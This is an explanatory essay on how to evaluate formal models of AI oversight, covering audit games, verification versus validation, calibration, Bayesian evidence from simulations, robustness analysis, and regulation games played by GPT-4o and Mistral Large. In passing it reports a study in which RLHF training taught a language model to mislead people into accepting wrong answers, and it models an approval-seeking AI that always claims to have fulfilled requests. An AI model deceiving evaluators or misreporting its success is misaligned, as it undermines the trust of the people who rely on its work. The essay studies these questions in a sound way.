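# What Counts as Evidence for Formal Models of AI Oversight

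## What an oversight model is, and how models are checked

A formal model of AI oversight is a set of equations, game rules or program code that represents how people, institutions or AI systems supervise AI systems or the companies that develop them. Researchers build such models because real oversight is hard to experiment on. Nobody can run the same AI industry twice, once with heavy fines and once with light ones, to see which version turns out safer. In a model, a researcher can vary the fine and work out what would follow, given the model's other assumptions. Finding out whether the result also holds for actual companies and regulators takes a different kind of evidence. Engineers who simulate traffic, weapons and spacecraft have argued about that kind of evidence since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

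### A developer and a regulator

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system. It can do the safety work it promised, at a cost *c*, or skip it. A regulator can audit the company, at a cost *k*, or not. An audit always uncovers skipped work, and the company then pays a penalty *F*, which covers the fine and the expense of doing the work late. If the company skips the work and the regulator doesn't audit, the public suffers a harm of size *b*, which the regulator counts as its own loss. Assume that *F* is larger than *c*, so the penalty can deter the company, and that *b* is larger than *k*, so an audit can be worth making.

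| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the safety work | developer −*c*, regulator −*k* | developer −*c*, regulator 0 |
| Developer skips it | developer −*F*, regulator −*k* | developer 0, regulator −*b* |

Game theorists call the company and the regulator the players, and the entries in the table their payoffs. If the regulator never audited, the company would skip the work. If the company always skipped it, the regulator would always audit. The company would then do better to comply, which would make the audits a waste of money. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be somewhat unpredictable.

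If the regulator audits with probability *a*, skipping costs the company *aF* on average and complying costs it *c*, so the two are equal when *a* = *c*/*F*. If the company skips with probability *s*, not auditing costs the regulator *sb* on average and auditing costs it *k*, so the two are equal when *s* = *k*/*b*. The model's predictions are these two values, at which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium.

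The penalty *F* does not appear in the formula for how often the company skips its safety work. Doubling the fine halves how often the regulator audits, but the company skips that work exactly as often as before. To reduce skipping, a government would have to make audits cheaper or give the regulator a larger stake in preventing harm.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions that an audit never misses anything, that both sides know all the payoffs, and that the regulator cannot commit in advance to a fixed rate of audits. If only the last assumption changes, so that the regulator can publicly commit to auditing slightly more often than *c*/*F*, the company always complies. A larger fine is then useful because it secures the same compliance with fewer audits.

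Published models have this same structure. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a game between an AI operator and an auditor who checks whether the operator has really removed people's data from a trained model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to delete, and the auditor chooses how hard to inspect, both on continuous scales. The operator's payoff is the usefulness of its model, minus the expected fine and the usefulness it would lose if the auditor forced a correction. *Governing AI Forgetting* assumes that the auditor knows the key facts about the trained model, because EU registries and investigative powers could supply them, and that neither side sees the other's move, because real audits often come unannounced. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists a case closer to the developer and regulator above as one its simulation could model. A developer commits to a future allocation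 for safety, a regulator checks some time later, and the developer faces a penalty if it has broken its promise.

Researchers use games between developers, regulators and users to compare rules and incentives before anyone adopts them. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, put the media in the role a regulator would otherwise fill. Researchers use models of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones to estimate how much more capable the stronger system can be before supervision fails. They use forecasts of AI progress to judge policies, for example by estimating how long a pause in training would delay dangerous capabilities.

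### Two questions about any model

Simulation engineers check a model in two ways, which Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation, and Testing*, calls verification and validation. Verification checks whether the mathematics and code correctly carry out the model its makers intended. Validation checks whether evidence from outside the model shows that it represents the real system well enough for a stated use. In the audit game, verification would catch an algebra mistake that turned *k*/*b* into *b*/*k*, or a line of code that charged the fine to the regulator, while validation would require observing companies and regulators.

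The US Department of Defense has made both checks policy for military simulations. Its *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a model and its data "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". It defines validation as determining the degree to which they are "an accurate representation of the real world", judged "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The department wants that use described in writing, including the class of problem, how the user will apply the model and the kind of output. An official then accredits the model only for that use.

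The condition about use matters because a model can be accurate for one quantity and poor for another. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) concludes that simply declaring a model "validated" is unjustified. A proper statement names the quantity the model predicts, the accuracy, and the range of conditions. This position is milder than the view that nobody can ever validate a model of nature. The audit game might correctly predict that cheaper audits reduce skipping but be badly wrong about how much skipping there is. It would then be good enough for choosing between two reforms, but useless for setting an inspection budget.

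The meanings of "verification" and "validation" took a long time to settle. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, report that early writers used the words interchangeably or used one word for both ideas. A much-cited 1967 article by Naylor and Finger had "verification" in its title but discussed validation techniques, and clear definitions may have first appeared in 1968. Usage still varies. Hollmann, Cristiá and Frydman (2014), in *A Family of Simulation Criteria to Guide DEVS Models Validation*, check simulation models against the requirements for a system, meaning what somebody wants the system to do. This makes sense for a system that an engineer is about to build, but it carries over badly to an existing industry, which may not behave as anyone wants.

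Balci offers a simple test for doubtful cases. A check is validation if it compares the model's behavior with that of the system the model represents, and verification otherwise, regardless of what its makers call it.

### Parameters and structural assumptions

Balci's running example is a road junction in Blacksburg, Virginia. Drivers complained about the rush-hour wait, and the town hired consultants to compare traffic-light timings. The consultants collected data on the gaps between arriving vehicles in each lane and on the share of drivers who turned right. These are parameters, values that a model needs and that data can supply. The consultants left pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles out of the model because they judged their effect negligible. That is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of a model, such as who acts, what they want or the shape of a curve. Counting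 more cars would make the parameters more precise but would not show whether leaving out the pedestrians was safe.

In the audit game, the four costs are parameters. The model also assumes that there is a single regulator, that an audit never misses a violation, and that the company acts by weighing its expected losses. These structural assumptions are easier to overlook because no number in the model represents them, so people are less likely to think of varying them.

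*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies which found that, on average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. If that pattern holds for the task being modeled, the natural way to model a human reviewer, as an extra filter that can only remove an AI system's mistakes, has the wrong structure, and no value for the reviewer's accuracy will correct it.

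*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves or rejects an AI agent's actions and tires as the requests pile up. Its main result depends on a fatigue model that is plausible but assumed. The paper acknowledges this and notes that even a small pilot study would allow the assumed fatigue to be replaced with measured fatigue.

### Why fitted data cannot also be the test

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model's output fits known data. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) gives "tuning" as another word for it. An out-of-sample test compares the model's predictions with data not used to build or calibrate the model.

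The National Research Council illustrates both with a bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 meters but has a tower only 60 meters tall. The model assumes constant gravity and no air, so a fall from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Verification compares the program's output with this exact formula. Calibration treats *g* as unknown, somewhere between 8 and 12 meters per second squared, and narrows it down using timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 meters. The drop from 60 meters is kept out of the fitting as a test, and the measured time agrees well with the prediction. The committee is still cautious about the prediction for 100 meters, where there are no data.

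The program leaves out air resistance, which matters little for a bowling ball but a lot for a basketball, because a basketball is much lighter. If the standard drag formula describes the real fall, a basketball with a mass of 0.62 kilograms, a radius of 12 centimeters and a drag coefficient of 0.5 takes about 6.2 seconds to fall 100 meters. The program, with the correct *g* of 9.8, gives 4.5 seconds. It has no bug, but the equation it solves omits drag, just as a bridge calculation can be free of error and still start from half the real load.

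Now suppose that the experimenter does not know *g* and fits it to basketball drops from 10 to 50 meters. The best fit is about 7.5 m/s², far too low, because weaker gravity compensates for the air resistance that the program leaves out. With that value the program reproduces all five times to within 0.2 seconds, about the timing error that the committee allows for, so anyone who looked only at those drops would be satisfied. But the predicted time is 0.3 seconds too short at 60 meters and more than a second too short at 100 meters.

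The five drops could not reveal the fault because the experimenter had chosen *g* to fit them. Calibrating a parameter can hide a structural mistake, so that a model fits the data used to calibrate it but fails to predict new results. Data not used in the fitting can reveal the mistake, but only within the range they cover. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model compares favorably with the evidence.

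The same caution applies when modelers take their parameters from official figures. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that try to game a regulator's monitoring, and takes some of its parameters from summary statistics published under the EU's Digital Services Act. The paper states that this does not validate the simulator for any platform. It draws conclusions only about how specific monitoring policies perform against specific gaming strategies in the simulator, and makes no claim about how regulated firms behave. Realistic inputs make a simulation more relevant, but they don't show that its companies cheat the way real ones do.

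### Comparing a model with itself

Verification can be very thorough. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), which models AI governance through audits as a game, comes with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper distinguishes between results that Lean proves from first principles and results that still depend on an explicit hypothesis, and it lists the three remaining hypotheses. Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the premises, but it cannot check the premises against real auditors.

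A simulation can also produce a dataset large enough to look empirical. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) compares five kinds of regulation and records 2.88 million rows of simulated firms' actions, risk scores, profits and encounters with the regulator. The program generated every row, so the data contain no observations of real firms. The rows are good evidence about what the program does, and they let the researchers trace which rule produces which behavior in the simulation.

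Comparing a model with another simulation can have some value as validation. NASA allows the standard of comparison, which it calls the referent, to be a more detailed simulation instead of the real system. For example, an engineer might check a quick formula for the lift of a wing against a full simulation of the airflow. This works if the simulation includes things that the formula leaves out and has itself been shown to agree with wind tunnel tests and flights. Those tests and flights then provide indirect evidence about the formula.

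Published work on AI oversight nonetheless reports a much weaker kind of agreement as validation. A researcher derives a formula, such as the *k*/*b* of the audit game, then writes a program in which simulated companies and regulators play that game thousands of times and shift toward the choices that have earned higher payoffs. Averaged over a long run, the companies skip their safety work in a fraction *k*/*b* of the rounds, and the researcher reports that simulations validate the theory. By Balci's test this is verification, which is useful because it catches slips in the algebra and bugs in the code. But the program uses the same payoffs as the formula and also assumes that audits never miss. If real audits miss half of what they look for, the formula and the program will still match even though both are wrong.

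## What proofs and simulations can and cannot establish

In the audit game of the previous section, a developer complies once the audit probability passes *c*/*F*, the cost of its safety work divided by the penalty for skipping it. If the work costs 2 million dollars and the penalty is 10 million, the threshold is 20%. To check this, a researcher programs 5,000 simulated developers to follow this rule and raises the audit probability one percentage point at a time. The developers all skip the work at 19% and all comply at 21%, and the researcher reports that the simulation confirms the threshold.

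But suppose real developers believe audits are four times as common as they are. They would start to comply at a true audit probability of 5%, because they would take it for 20%. A regulator that relied on the model would then pay for four times as many audits as it needed. The simulation would still produce the same results, because the program contains the researcher's rule and no information about what real developers believe.

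### The simulated agreement in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the problem exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds of *H* after the evidence = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence *E* is if the hypothesis *H* is true with how probable it is if *H* is false. Let *H* be the hypothesis that real developers start to comply at 20%, and let *E* be the fact that the simulated ones do. The program produces *E* whether real developers start to comply at 20% or at 5%. Even if bugs make *E* only 95% likely, it is 95% likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so someone who gave *H* even odds before the simulation should still give it even odds afterwards. Simulating a million developers doesn't change this, because the ratio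 is still 1.

Observing even three real developers can greatly change the probability of *H*, whereas no number of simulated developers can change it at all. Suppose a regulator audits at a rate of 10%, and a researcher finds three developers under that regulator that all did their safety work. Suppose also that each had only a 10% chance of complying at this audit rate if the true threshold is 20%, perhaps out of concern for its reputation, and a 90% chance if the threshold is 5%. If the three decided independently, the likelihood ratio is (0.1/0.9)³, or 1/729, and the probability of *H* falls from 50% to about 0.14%. These numbers are invented, and a real study would have to work hard to justify them.

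The same simulation does provide good evidence that the researcher got the algebra right. Suppose the researcher was 90% sure of the formula, and that the program would match a correct formula 99% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A match should then raise confidence in the formula to about 99.4%. People who report such a match as validation usually have real evidence, but it supports the algebra rather than the claim they are making.

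### A machine-checked theorem about users

A proof has the same limit, which *The Two Genie Game* illustrates well because its verification is so thorough. The paper models a village with two genies. One stands for an AI system trained purely to win users' approval, an extreme version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This genie always claims to have fulfilled the wish. The other genie audits itself. It estimates the harm each possible action would do, asks questions, and sometimes refuses or proposes a different wish. Villagers talk about how their wishes turned out, and occasionally one compares genies with a neighbor and switches.

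The first main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, there is a tipping point in the share of users on the audited system, and gives an equation for it. Above that share, the audited system looks better to the average user, so adoption tends to spread; below it, the community tends to drift back to the approval-seeking system. The second main theorem assumes that the community draws on a shared resource that only runs down, such as money, computing power or patience. Under some further conditions, the audited system can take over before the resource runs out if the number of effectively independent users lies between a floor and a ceiling. The wait for a lucky run of adoptions grows exponentially with the size of the community, so the ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the resource, and a much larger resource makes room for only slightly more users.

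Lean, the proof-checking language, verifies the formula for the chance that a single adopter's choice eventually spreads to everyone. It also verifies that the stated conditions are enough to favor the audited system in the long run, and it verifies the bound behind the ceiling. Three hypotheses remain outside the proof:

- The audited system's perceived advantage at any high level of adoption, such as 80%, must at least make up for its disadvantage at the mirror-image level, 20%. Lean proves sufficient conditions for this in particular families of cases, but it does not follow from the model in general.
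- The general theorem about reaching the tipping point in time takes some smoothness conditions as given, and the paper does not derive all of them for this particular model.
- An approximate formula for the waiting time contains a factor that the paper takes from classical theory. The main results do not use it.

These are open mathematical problems, and someone may well solve them. The model's claims about people, however, are assumptions. Users must share their experiences well enough for the community to notice patterns and not just isolated stories. The community's memory of harm must never fade. A neighbor who switched yesterday must count for as much as one with years of experience, and the paper concedes that adoption could come late or fail to take off if new converts carry less weight. Users must also differ in how much shared experience they need to change their minds, with a long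 tail of stubborn people. The paper takes that pattern from a tradition in sociology and does not measure it. Finally, the audit must weigh harms roughly as the community does. Otherwise, the audited system can win over the whole community and leave it worse off, and nothing in the model would correct the mistake.

Everything else depends on the assumption that users can tell, immediately or eventually, when a request was not really fulfilled. If they never notice, they have no failures to tell their neighbors about and no harm to remember. The paper states this assumption without evidence.

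*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) bears directly on this assumption. Participants had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After RLHF training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, and they accepted wrong answers more often. This counts against the assumption, because the training that defines the approval-seeking genie also weakened people's ability to spot wrong answers, which is supposed to defeat it. But the experiment did not test what people learn in hindsight, for example when a program crashes a week later. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

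The paper's tipping point depends heavily on how much of the approval-seeking system's exaggeration shared experience can correct. The main illustrations set this share at 80%. For the paper's representative community, the Hill family (one of its four distributions), and an audited system that is slightly less useful to the individual, the tipping point is then about 23% of users. If users often can't tell, shared experience corrects less of the exaggeration. When the correctable share is 20%, the tipping point is 60% of users. When it is below about 14%, there is no tipping point, and the audited system loses ground even if everyone starts out with it. All of these results follow from the same equation, so a proof can't establish which one applies without a measurement of users.

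### Are simulations arguments or experiments?

Running a simulation feels much like running an experiment. The researcher sets the conditions, runs the program and may be surprised by the result. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether this similarity gives simulations any of an experiment's power to reveal facts about the world.

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that there are only two relevant ways to learn about the world: discovery, which requires contact with the thing under study, and inference, which draws out what existing knowledge implies. In their account, a simulation is a very long inference, so its conclusions can be no better supported than its assumptions.

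They test this view on simulations that use random numbers, which look like the hardest case for it. One of their examples estimates π/4 by picking random values of *x* between 0 and 1 and averaging √(1 − *x*²). In one series of runs, 100 random numbers give 0.816 and 10,000 give 0.7851, while the true value is about 0.7854. Each random number is unpredictable, like an instrument reading, but the researcher would get nearly the same answer with numbers from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or an ordinary algorithm, and would learn nothing about the source. A good simulation is designed so that the quirks of its random number source do not matter. The same applies to simulated developers. Random mistakes make them look more lifelike, but the researcher chose how often they occur.

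Beisbart and Norton maintain that something can be an argument even if no human being could follow it. They point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which needed a computer to solve about 100,000 smaller problems. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could not certify all of it, though proof-checking software has since done so. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that since nobody can inspect every step of a large simulation, trust in it has to come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

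Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, gives more weight to the likeness between models and experiments, finding that economists build and use mathematical models and laboratory experiments in similar ways. She still ranks experiments higher, because a laboratory contains real people making real decisions, however artificial the setting. A model's results can surprise its maker, but the maker can always trace them back to what went into the model. An experiment can also "confound", by producing behavior that existing theory cannot explain. Economists saw this when people kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other. They first suspected a fault in the experiments and later accepted the behavior as real.

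For this to happen, the participants must be free to act in ways the experimenter did not expect. Morgan concludes that where a theory fully determines behavior in advance, the results can neither confirm nor refute it. This applies fully to the 5,000 simulated developers, because the rule they follow is the theory under test. Language models playing the developers have more freedom, though they are still not companies. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2023) questions Morgan's distinction between surprising and confounding results by looking at thought experiments and theoretical derivations, but her point about predetermined behavior does not depend on exactly where that distinction is drawn.

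Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, goes further than Morgan and holds that simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense, because a computer is a physical object that a researcher sets up and observes. Eric Winsberg, whose 2003 account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, emphasizes that deciding which simulation results to rely on takes skill and effort, as it does in a laboratory.

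Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that in an experiment a researcher intervenes on an object and observes it to learn how that same object behaves. Someone simulating an AI industry intervenes on and observes a computer, but wants to learn about the industry. He suggests that simulations often model possible experiments, which would explain why the two look so alike. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* takes a middle position, accepting that simulations obey the logic of valid arguments but treating them as "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing.

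This dispute matters less for oversight models than one might expect, because the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the simulation of 5,000 developers is an experiment or an argument. Parker herself, in a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, writes that conclusions about the real system "cannot be automatic, but rather require justification". If the simulation is an experiment, it is an experiment on a computer that follows the 20% rule, and applying the result to companies requires evidence that they follow the rule too. If it is an argument, the rule is a premise that needs the same evidence.

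### What running the program does teach

Simulation can still be informative, because people rarely see everything that their assumptions imply, and an inference can surprise the person who makes it. In *The Argument from Surprise*, Currie (2017) explains that scientists can be surprised in this way, by combining pieces of knowledge that nobody had combined before, as well as by new observations.

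The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two groups live on a chessboard, and anyone with too few neighbors of their own group moves to a free square. Mixed boards became fully segregated even when people had only a mild preference for neighbors like themselves. This did not show that any real city became segregated that way. But anyone who had assumed that only strong prejudice could produce segregation now has to consider that mild preferences might too, which makes a segregated city weaker evidence of strong prejudice. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model helps work out how likely segregation is given mild preferences, but the evidence still has to come from observing the city.

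Suppose that developers in the audit example don't know the audit rate, and each estimates it from ten past cases it has heard about. At a true rate of 25%, which is above the threshold, every developer should comply. But about 24% of them will have heard of at most one audit in ten cases, so they estimate the rate at 10% or less and don't comply. Compliance then rises gradually with the audit rate instead of jumping at the threshold, even though no developer's attitude to risk has changed. A regulator who had read only the formula would not expect this, but could find out how companies actually learn about audits.

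Simulations also expose mistakes. If the simulated threshold had appeared at 10%, the researcher would have looked for the cause and might have found that the program charged every fine twice.

Finally, a simulation can show which inputs matter most through sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see how much each one changes the result. If the fine could be anywhere from 8 to 12 million, the threshold lies between about 17% and 25%. If developers might believe that audits are anywhere from one to four times as common as they are, it lies between 5% and 20%. The simulation cannot establish what developers believe, but because the second range is wider, a researcher with money for only one study should spend it on that question rather than on the exact size of the fine.

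### When agreement between models counts

When an assumption is in doubt, modelers often change it and check whether the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins described this approach in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) as building several similar but distinct models and looking for predictions they share. He summed up the hope behind it as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called the shared predictions robust theorems.

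Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* distinguishes three versions of this robustness analysis. The first varies the parameters, as ecologists did for 14 of the 16 parameters in BEFORE, a simulation of European beech forests. The second changes the model's structure by adding or removing a cause. In the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, for example, the two populations rise and fall forever, but adding any upper limit on population makes the cycles die down. The third keeps the causes but changes the mathematics. If the Lotka–Volterra model uses discrete time steps instead of continuous time, its cycles no longer keep a constant size.

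The same test applies to the audit game. In that game, the company skips its safety work a fraction *k*/*b* of the time, where *k* is the cost of an audit and *b* is the harm from skipped work, so cheaper audits reduce skipping. If an audit catches skipped work only with probability *q*, the fraction becomes *k*/(*qb*), so the company skips twice as often when audits miss half of the skipped work. Cheaper audits still reduce skipping in this case. But if the regulator can publicly commit to an audit rate that deters skipping, cheaper audits have no effect on skipping because there is none left to reduce. Anyone using the result therefore needs to know whether the real regulator can make such a commitment.

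Weisberg describes three steps from a model to the world, the last of which is robustness analysis. Deriving a result shows only that if a real system has the model's structure, the result will hold there, other things being equal. Validation then supports the claim that the system has that structure in the relevant respects. Robustness analysis helps rule out the possibility that the result came from one of the model's simplifications. A proof in Lean or a simulation that matches its formula completes only the first step.

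In their 1993 critique of Levins, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober questioned why agreement among false models should count as evidence. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But we usually know that all of them are false, and they may agree simply because they share a feature that the world lacks.

Replying in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni accept that robustness analysis is no substitute for data, but they separate two kinds of assumption. Some describe the mechanism the modeler believes in, such as companies weighing fines against savings. Others, such as an infinitely large population, make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives many different choices of the convenient assumptions, it probably comes from the mechanism rather than from any of them, so whatever evidence supports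 the mechanism also supports the result. This seems right, but for many oversight models the mechanism itself is in doubt, and varying the convenient assumptions does not reduce that doubt.

The reply also requires that the models' errors be independent. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of showing that cheaper audits reduce skipping if they do, and a 30% chance of showing it if they don't. If one such model shows the effect, the likelihood ratio is 3. If three models with independent errors all show it, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If all three inherit their errors from one shared assumption, the ratio stays at 3, as it would for a hundred such models. If the shared assumption guarantees the result whatever real companies do, the ratio is 1, as it was for the 5,000 simulated developers. Climate modelers face this problem because some of their models share code.

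*The Two Genie Game* includes a robustness check of this kind, repeating its analysis with four mathematical families of curves for how readily users change their minds. In all four, the audited system wins in some communities, could hold on in others though the odds favor its rival, and cannot survive in the rest. This is useful because it shows that the broad result does not depend on one convenient curve. But all four versions assume that users can tell when a request has failed, talk about it, and never forget, and a fifth curve would share those assumptions. A check with separate sources of error would need a different method, such as following real users for several months and counting how many of an AI system's failures they notice.

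## Regulation games played by language models

Since 2024, a group around The Anh Han of Teesside University has built a family of games about AI regulation, analyzed them mathematically, and then given language models the payoffs and had them play. Unlike programmed players, language models draw on material the researchers did not write, so their choices could in principle differ from the theory's predictions. But it is hard to say what either a match or a mismatch would show about real companies and regulators.

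### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these games, which has populations of users, developers and regulators. A user either trusts and adopts an AI system or doesn't use it. A developer either pays for safety or skips it, and a regulator either enforces the rules or avoids the cost of doing so. One member of each population plays in each game, and their three choices together determine what each of them earns. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using values from the paper's simulations and assuming that an unsafe system harms its users slightly.

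| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't use the system, nobody earns anything, but a developer that made it safe or a regulator that enforced the rules still loses the 0.5 it spent.

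The regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts, on the assumption that its funding grows with the use of AI. Enforcing the rules subtracts 0.5 from its payoff, and punishing an unsafe developer subtracts another 0.5, so the regulator gets a higher payoff by not enforcing, whatever the others do. Heavier fines on developers don't change this, because the fine isn't part of the regulator's payoff. The regulator in the audit game had a reason to audit because it counted harm to the public as its own loss. The regulator's payoff in this game leaves out that harm, so its failure to enforce follows directly from the assumed payoffs.

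The players don't work any of this out. Alalawi and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. From time to time, a player with average payoff *A* looks at a random member of its own population, whose average payoff is *B*, and adopts that member's strategy with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*B* − *A*)))

This is the Fermi function, which comes from physics. If the two players earn the same, the player copies with a probability of one half. The probability rises toward 1 as the other player earns more and falls toward 0 as the other player earns less. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At 0.1, the value in the simulations, a regulator that earns 3.5 by enforcing copies a lax one that earns 4 with a probability of about 51%. At a β of 10, the probability would be about 99%. Strategies with a small advantage therefore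 spread slowly and with many reversals in the simulations. Players also occasionally switch at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

Each population in the simulations has 100 members. A hundred regulators copying one another resemble competing private audit firms, which Alalawi and colleagues also have in mind, more than they resemble a national agency.

Suppose the government now rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, and the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5. If every user adopts, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators start enforcing, and developers switch to safety. Regulators then have few unsafe developers to catch, so they stop enforcing, and unsafe development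 returns.

Users can break the cycle if they adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then has no users to fund it and earns nothing, while one that enforces at a cost of 0.5 earns 3.5 as long as developers are safe. Alalawi and colleagues find that, at this low cost, conditional trust can lead to trusting users, safe developers and regulators that enforce. Conditional trust fails when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator facing safe developers loses 1 by enforcing and nothing by not enforcing. In that case, if unsafe systems are still of some use to people, conditional trust makes adoption lower than if users had trusted everyone.

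Alalawi and colleagues conclude that discerning users are vital. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that users know, without effort and before they decide, how well the regulator is doing. They present the model as a tool for examining what policymakers must assume, and they call for its predictions to be tested against real interactions.

### A fourth population, and a claim of validation

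*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a population of journalists and other commentators, who advise users for or against adoption. A commentator can either guess or pay for an investigation, which always leads to the right recommendation. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. The commentators investigate developers in one version of the game and regulators in the other.

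When commentators always investigate developers, nobody uses an unsafe system, so developers choose safety even though regulators do nothing. The paper calls this "soft" regulation. But commentators also act in their own interest. If guesses are wrong half the time and every user follows the advice, investigating is worthwhile only when it costs less than half the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. For an investigation that costs 5, that sum must be more than 10. When commentators investigate regulators instead, the results resemble those for conditional trust in the earlier game.

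Balabanova and colleagues also study infinitely large populations, using equations in which a strategy's share grows faster the more it earns compared with the alternatives. They use algebra to find which end states are stable. They then solve the same equations numerically and introduce the results as "validating the analytical observations". By Balci's test this is verification, because nothing from outside the model enters the comparison.

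Checking a program's output against the algebra is still worth doing. In the paper's printed equations for regulators, one factor contains the share of safe developers where it should contain the share of regulators that enforce. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's general formula has the right term. A program that copied the misprint could push the share of enforcing regulators below zero, which the check would catch. However, the check could not reveal that real journalists keep their audience after a wrong recommendation.

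### GPT-4o and Mistral Large take the roles

The second half of the paper replaces the copying rule with language models. Four agents play the regulator, the developer, the user and the commentator. All four are GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. They play a single round and cannot communicate. Each agent's prompt describes the situation, lists the four players' payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and includes instructions to maximize the agent's own rewards and reply only with its choice.

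The agents played as the theory predicts in several respects. When commentators investigated developers, regulators never enforced and developers mostly chose safety. Users adopted, and commentators investigated when the gain in reputation was large enough. The agents followed the theory less closely when commentators investigated regulators instead. The theory predicts that regulators enforce over a wide range of conditions, but the agents mostly did not, although Mistral Large enforced slightly more than GPT-4o. The developers' choices also departed from the theory.

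Much of the agreement required no insight into regulation. Balabanova and colleagues print one of the regulator's prompts in full, and in it not enforcing (Option B) gives the regulator a higher payoff than enforcing (Option A), whatever the other players choose. An agent only has to compare pairs of numbers to conclude that it should never enforce. The user's choice was about as easy, because in the main experiments even an unsafe system has some value, so adopting it never gives the user a lower payoff than not adopting it.

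The developer's choice is harder because the best answer depends on what the others do. In the printed prompt, the commentator and the regulator both earn more from Option B, which means guessing for the commentator and not enforcing for the regulator. A developer that works this out should skip safety, since safety would then lower its payoff by 0.5. But a developer that ignores the other players and averages its own payoffs over the listed outcomes gets 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for skipping it. An agent could therefore choose safety without any strategic thinking.

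The labels are another problem. The researchers called every player's choices Option A and Option B so that loaded words such as "trust" would not influence the agents, but the prompt never states what each option means. Its opening mentions lenient regulation before strict, fast development before cautious, and rejecting AI before adopting it. In the payoffs, however, Option A is the strict, cautious or adopting choice, depending on the role. An agent that matched the letters to the descriptions in order would therefore get three of the four roles backwards. If it relied only on the payoffs, it made little use of what it had learned about regulators from its training text, and that knowledge is the main reason to prefer a language model to a simple program.

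### Different models, different conclusions

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, tested the three-player game more widely, varying the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching unsafe developers and the harm from unsafe systems. They had the same two language models play single rounds and series of ten. Their abstract describes the agents as more "pessimistic" than the theory predicts, meaning less trusting and more inclined to defect, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table shows roughly what happened in single rounds when users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation.

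| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Users trust, developers are safe, regulators enforce | Largely as in the theory | Mostly no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement |
| High | Cooperation never emerges, or comes and goes | More trust and compliance than in the theory | Mostly no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement |

Each language model's results matched the theory in one row and departed from it in the other. Researchers who tested only GPT-4o would have reported that conditional trust encourages cooperation, while those who tested only Mistral Large would have reported that it destroys cooperation.

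When users could not see the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's users mostly stayed away, but its regulators enforced more often than the theory predicts. GPT-4o's agents were therefore more distrustful than predicted, but they did not defect more. Mistral Large remained cooperative even when enforcement greatly reduced the regulator's payoff.

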